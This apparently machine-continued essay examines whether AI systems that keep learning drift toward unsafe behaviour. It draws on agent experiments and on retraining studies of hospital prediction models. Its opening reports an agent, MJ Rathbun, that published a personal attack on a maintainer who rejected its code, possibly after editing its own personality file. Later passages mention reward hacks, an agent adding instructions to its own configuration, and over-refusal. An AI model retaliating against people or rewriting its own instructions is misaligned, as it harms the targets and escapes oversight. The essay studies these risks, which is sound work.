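There is little evidence of safety drift in agents outside the laboratory. Tay, GPT-4o and Composer's reward hacks are all cases of feedback from real users going wrong, but none involved an agent that rewrote its own instructions. The best-known possible case is from February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

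Its anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denied requesting the article or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and ended with an invitation for the agent to update it as it learned who it was.

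It is unknown whether the agent wrote the combative lines. Shambaugh weighs the evidence in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Several lines resemble AI writing, the default file includes an instruction for agents to edit it, and the operator could not say when the two lines above had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. But some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", and the operator had a reason to play down their part.

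Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person posed as an agent at 5%. He thinks the file was probably a mixture of the operator's lines and the agent's edits. These are one victim's careful guesses, and the only activity logs cover what the agent did in public. Even if the agent acted alone, it may have been following a file that its operator wrote, in which case a fixed agent could have done the same. A dated record of every change to the file would have settled this. The OpenClaw agent that Sheth and colleagues describe is a clearer case of self-editing, because it added instructions to its own configuration every night.

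### Results that point the other way

Safety did not always decline. Han and colleagues set up negotiations in which some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down, and counted proposals that went against an agent's assigned role. Over six rounds, these violations became more common for an ordinary Qwen3 model and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed rare for a version of Qwen3 with extra training in following its role. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection, but in this test the protection from the extra training lasted. However, keeping to a role in a negotiation is easier than refusing a harmful request.

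Adaptation can also repair behaviour that has stopped working. When Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor of his simulated bacterium, a frozen controller steered away from food, while a population that could still adapt acquired a working controller. His controllers had only twenty adjustable numbers, so this is weak evidence about language models.

A better reason for doubt is that several of the language-model agents received no feedback on the harm they did, so they could not learn from it. Das and colleagues told their agents how well they had completed each task but hid the safety scores. Absolute Zero rewarded working code, and the workflow software rewarded correct answers to programming problems. Zhao and colleagues came closest to providing balanced experience by mixing lessons with refusals, and safety held up much better, though usefulness fell somewhat. Complaints from real users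 would supply some of the missing feedback, but not about harm that users cannot see, so complaints would probably reduce drift without ending it.

None of these experiments tested the newest models, such as Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2. Results from slightly older models do not suggest that greater ability solves the problem. Of the seven models that Shao and colleagues tested, GPT-5 resisted misleading histories best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model, resisted them worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the safest web agent throughout the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the success rate of attacks on it rose by more than a quarter.

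### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would randomly assign copies of one current model to several hundred people, who would use them for ordinary work over several months. Some copies would stay fixed, others would learn only from whether they completed their tasks, and a third group would also learn from reports of harm. Researchers would choose the safety tests in advance, without searching for cases that favoured one side. Each week they would copy every agent into a sandbox, test the copy and delete it, so that no agent could learn from the tests.

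Testers would need to count attempts at harmful tasks separately from successes, because a more skilful agent succeeds more often even if it is no more willing to try them. They would also need to include harmless requests, to catch agents that stayed safe by refusing too much. If an agent got worse, they could remove one saved note or tool at a time and repeat the test. Das and colleagues say this step is needed to trace a failure to a particular change.

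Small changes are easy to confuse with noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a study in which misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, where some of that gap may come from the AI model that judges the answers. It recommends a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same unchanged model and check that the measured difference is zero. Researchers would need about 4,000 answers from each group, spread over many agents, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 0.4% to 0.9%.

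If the copies that learned from reports of harm stayed as safe as the fixed copies, the drift would seem to come from faulty feedback, which operators could correct. If they drifted too, operators would have reason to train copies offline and test each change before deploying it.

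## Is a fixed system safer than one that keeps learning?

Training copies offline and testing each change takes time, and meanwhile the version in use gets older. Behdin and colleagues regard that ageing as a danger in itself, so they deny that a fixed system is safer.

An operator has three main options: release a model once and leave it alone, retrain it periodically and have people approve each new version, or let it update continuously without approval. The second option still counts as a fixed system, but the model never gets very old.

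Medicine provides the best evidence on these options, because hospitals record what later happens to each patient. Nearly all of this evidence comes from running old records through small models that estimate a single probability. It is therefore a better guide to how quickly models lose accuracy than to how a language-model agent would behave.

### How fixed models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each model learned from one year of records and then made predictions for later dates. Prediction quality declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, even though the researchers had left out any data with abrupt changes.

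That figure counts how many combinations got worse, not how much worse they got. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against taking it as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The patterns of decline are more useful to an operator. One neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, so anyone who watched only the median would have seen little wrong.

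*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed model with versions retrained on nine different schedules over the same five years. When a child arrives at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, the model estimates their chance of being admitted. Adding up those chances gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need that day.

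| Retraining schedule | Average error in the daily forecast |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 beds |
| Monthly | 2.7 beds |
| Every two months | 2.9 beds |
| Every six months | 3.5 beds |
| Yearly | 4.1 beds |
| Every three years | 5.9 beds |
| Never | 7.7 beds |

By 2024 the model that was never updated was off by 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. Its forecasts were mostly too low. But the chance that it ranked an admitted child as more likely to need a bed than one who went home had fallen only from 85% to 80%. Most published studies focus on this kind of ranking measure, which would have hidden much of the problem.

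The simulation had no human approval step, but its results suggest how much one would worsen the forecast. A model retrained monthly is half a month old on average. If staff took two weeks to approve each version, the average age would be a month, the same as if the model were retrained every two months with no review. The forecast would be worse by roughly 0.15 beds a day, which seems a small loss of accuracy for a chance to catch a bad update.

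*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), by Williams and Sinha's team, reports a similar pattern at a general hospital in the same city. Over six years, the average error was 7.4 beds for a fixed model, 4.5 with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly retraining. The difference between the two retraining schedules could easily be due to chance. Errors grew over time even in the retrained models, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier records, so recent changes had little effect on the model.

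### When updating helps, and when it makes no difference

Some models lose little accuracy over time. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compares an original model, one retrained from scratch and one updated incrementally, all tested on infections from 2023. The three did about equally well because resistance to the seven antibiotics studied had hardly changed.

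Conditions changed much faster in Toronto during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records from seven hospitals to simulate a model that predicts whether patients will die within two weeks. Updating the model whenever the incoming patient data changed worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or not at all. But training for too long on recent patients made the model lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

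*When to Retrain* (2026) seems to contradict the Toronto study on scheduled retraining. In its tests on artificial data, retraining at fixed intervals was more accurate than waiting for errors to rise, by 8.6 percentage points after an abrupt change and 9.8 during a gradual one. When the same conditions kept returning, waiting for errors did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The two studies may disagree because they used different triggers. A hospital can immediately see a change in who arrives, but errors have to occur before anyone can detect a rise in them.

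Some evidence also directly supports continuous learning. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, cite a study in which models checked the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Continual learning beat occasional retraining, and both beat a locked model. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), the model was trained at one hospital after another and got better at handling the differences between them. This is a good reason to train a model at many hospitals, but it doesn't show whether the model should keep changing at each one.

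### How a successful warning can spoil the next version

A bed forecast has little effect on which children need a bed, but a model that warns doctors about a patient in danger is meant to change what happens to that patient. If the doctors act on the warning and prevent the harm, the records show a patient with warning signs who did well, and a later model trained on those records can wrongly learn that the signs are harmless.

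Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital each year with a certain warning sign and 9,000 arrive without it. Without early treatment, 40% of those with the sign become critically ill, compared with 4% of the others.

1. A model trained on these records gives patients with the sign a risk of 40%. The hospital alerts doctors to any risk above 20%.
2. Doctors treat every patient with an alert, and the treatment prevents nine cases in ten. Only 40 of the 1,000 patients become critically ill, instead of 400.
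3. Engineers retrain the model on that year's records. Patients with the sign became critically ill 4% of the time, exactly like everyone else, so the new model treats the sign as harmless.
4. The alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 400 of them become critically ill the following year.

If engineers retrain the model every year on only the latest records, good and bad years alternate, and cases average 220 a year, compared with 40 under a fixed model. Including older records only delays the problem. The risk in the combined records is 22% after one year of alerts, which is still high enough to trigger an alert, but it falls to 16% after two years, and the alerts stop.

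Human approval would not necessarily prevent this. Judged against the latest records, the new model's estimate of 4% is exactly right and the old model's looks ten times too high, so a reviewer who compared them would approve the worse model. This is another example of performative prediction, although these warnings prevent illness, whereas the bank's forecasts helped cause defaults.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated the effect with 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. When the model was set to catch 90% of deaths, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on the altered records, so it raised more false alarms. One model could also spoil the data for another. A model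 that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if engineers built it after a model that predicted kidney injury had already influenced treatment.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They recommend that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected. The size of the damage depends on how often doctors follow a model and how well they can prevent the harm, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

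A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine that doctors reserve a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for one group of patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model lowers its estimate to 0%. Freezing the model would not protect these patients, because a fixed estimate of 9% would still exclude them, and nobody would find out if the machine later improved enough to save them.

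### Recovering the truth from altered records

Hospitals can learn what would happen without an alert by withholding it from a few patients at random. In the example, withholding alerts from 50 of the 1,000 patients would reveal the true risk of 40%, but about 18 of them would become critically ill unnecessarily. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses this ethical problem and proposes a statistical correction instead. If earlier research shows that the treatment prevents nine cases in ten, the 40 remaining cases imply there would have been 400 without it.

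The correction worked well in simulations, but it depends on knowing how effective the treatment is. If the treatment really prevents eight cases in ten, the same 40 cases imply that only 200 would have occurred without it. Without the correction, the better a model prevents harm, the less accurate it looks, so a hospital could abandon a tool that saves lives.

This difficulty does not arise when treatment cannot affect what the model predicts. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes software that recognises drug-resistant bacteria from a laboratory measurement. Later treatment cannot change whether the bacteria in the sample were resistant. The developers plan to retrain the software every six months, or sooner if its performance falls below set targets, and to release a new version only if it does at least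 as well as the old one on recent samples. That check is sound for this software, but it would have approved the harmful update in the warning-sign example.

Operators can also make smaller updates. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* recommends a simple adjustment that raises or lowers all of a model's estimates together without changing their order. In the example, this would reduce the estimate for patients with the sign from 40% to about 23%, so the alerts would continue. The estimate would still be too low, and the alerts would stop if the hospital had set its threshold at 25%, but an update that can change less of the model can go wrong in fewer ways. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that frequent recalibration of this general kind did better than other strategies.

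### Accuracy and safe conduct

A fixed model becomes less accurate because the world changes while its behaviour stays the same. An assistant with old medical knowledge may recommend a drug that doctors have since abandoned, but still refuse to write malware as reliably as it did at release. An adaptive assistant could keep its knowledge current but become less reliable at refusing such requests.

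Even in a simple medical model, an update can improve overall accuracy while making one kind of dangerous error more common. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance over more than 1.5 million later operations. They compared the original models with versions that software adjusted whenever the estimates drifted from actual outcomes.

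Six adjustments in ten years restored the accuracy of the model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital. But the adjusted model flagged a smaller share of the patients who did return than it had at the start, while the unadjusted model flagged a larger share. This is probably because returns had become less common. The unadjusted model overestimated the risk and so flagged more people. The adjustments lowered the estimates, so a patient whose score dropped from 10% to 8% would no longer reach the cut-off of 8.8%. Whether that makes the adjusted model less safe depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to check one unnecessarily.

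Updating also had mixed effects on fairness. The original pneumonia model lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients, and updating helped both groups, but the gap between them remained. In the hospital readmission model, updating brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size. The software monitored only the combined results for all patients, and men had ten times as many operations as women, so it could easily miss a problem that affected only women.

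### Failures that people notice

Early in the pandemic, a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced 43% more alerts than before, according to Davis and colleagues. One hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The increase was hard for doctors to miss and the alerts were simple to switch off, but doing so left patients without the warnings.

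The failure in Perth was much harder to notice. The fixed model's average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, but staff could have mistaken any one day's shortfall for an unusually busy day. Keeping a model fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that people will notice when it fails. It does make the cause easier to find, because if the same model starts to produce different results, something in its surroundings or its inputs must have changed. With continuous updating, the model may have changed as well.

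Forgetting is particularly easy to miss. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) warns that a system may adapt to one hospital's images and lose its ability to read earlier kinds. If those are now rare, the fault may go unnoticed until a patient with such a scan arrives. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends constantly monitoring systems that accumulate changes and, after each major change, separately checking that they can still do their earlier tasks.

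### How long a review is worth waiting for

A rough calculation can put the cost of ageing and the cost of bad updates on the same scale. Suppose that an outdated model costs its operator an extra $10 a day for each day since its last training. One update in 50 is faulty and does $25,000 of damage before anyone corrects it, so each update carries an expected cost of $500. If the operator updates the model every *t* days without review, the average daily cost is

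10 × *t*/2 + 500/*t*.

This cost is lowest at *t* = 10, at $100 a day. Suppose that reviewers catch four out of five faulty updates but take *r* days to review each update. The expected damage falls to $100 per update, and with the best interval between updates, the daily cost is about $45 + $10*r*. Ignoring the reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile if it takes less than five and a half days per update.

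| Situation | Longest review worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| As described | 5.5 days |
| The world changes a tenth as fast | 17 days |
| Each outdated prediction costs ten times as much | 1.7 days |
| Poor feedback lets reviewers catch only one faulty update in five | 1 day |
| A faulty update does 100 times as much damage because nobody can reverse it | 55 days |

If conditions hardly change, as with antibiotic resistance in 2023, even a very slow review does almost no harm, and most updates are unnecessary. Poor feedback weakens the case for review, but it also makes faulty updates more likely, so it may be better to stop updating until the feedback improves. The risk of irreversible harm favours a long review only if the update is the main danger. In a fast epidemic, an outdated model could also cause deaths while people checked its replacement.

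The calculation assumes that models degrade steadily, but Vela and colleagues found that they can also break down suddenly. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend a model quickly as well as a schedule for replacing it.

### A comparison that would settle the question

None of these studies compared all three options side by side in live use. A decisive trial could take one model, such as a sepsis warning system, and randomly assign 80 hospitals to four groups for the same three years. One group would use the original model throughout. Another would retrain it every month and have staff approve each version. A third would let it update continuously, and the last would use no model, to show whether any of the options helped patients.

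Assigning each hospital to a single version would keep one version's effects out of another version's data, as long as each group's model learned only from that group's patients. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials of this kind but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The length would be an advantage here, because one of the things the trial would measure is how models perform as they age.

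Researchers would measure deaths, missed cases and unnecessary treatments as well as accuracy, and report them separately for groups such as women and older patients. They would also record how long each fault went unnoticed, how long approvals took, and which patients received treatment because of an alert. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients in each of the groups being compared, and more in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

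A three-year trial would unfairly favour the fixed model if conditions in the hospitals barely changed. Researchers cannot control when an epidemic occurs, but they could have every hospital introduce a new laboratory test or records system partway through the trial, then compare how many patients were harmed before the performance of each group's model recovered.
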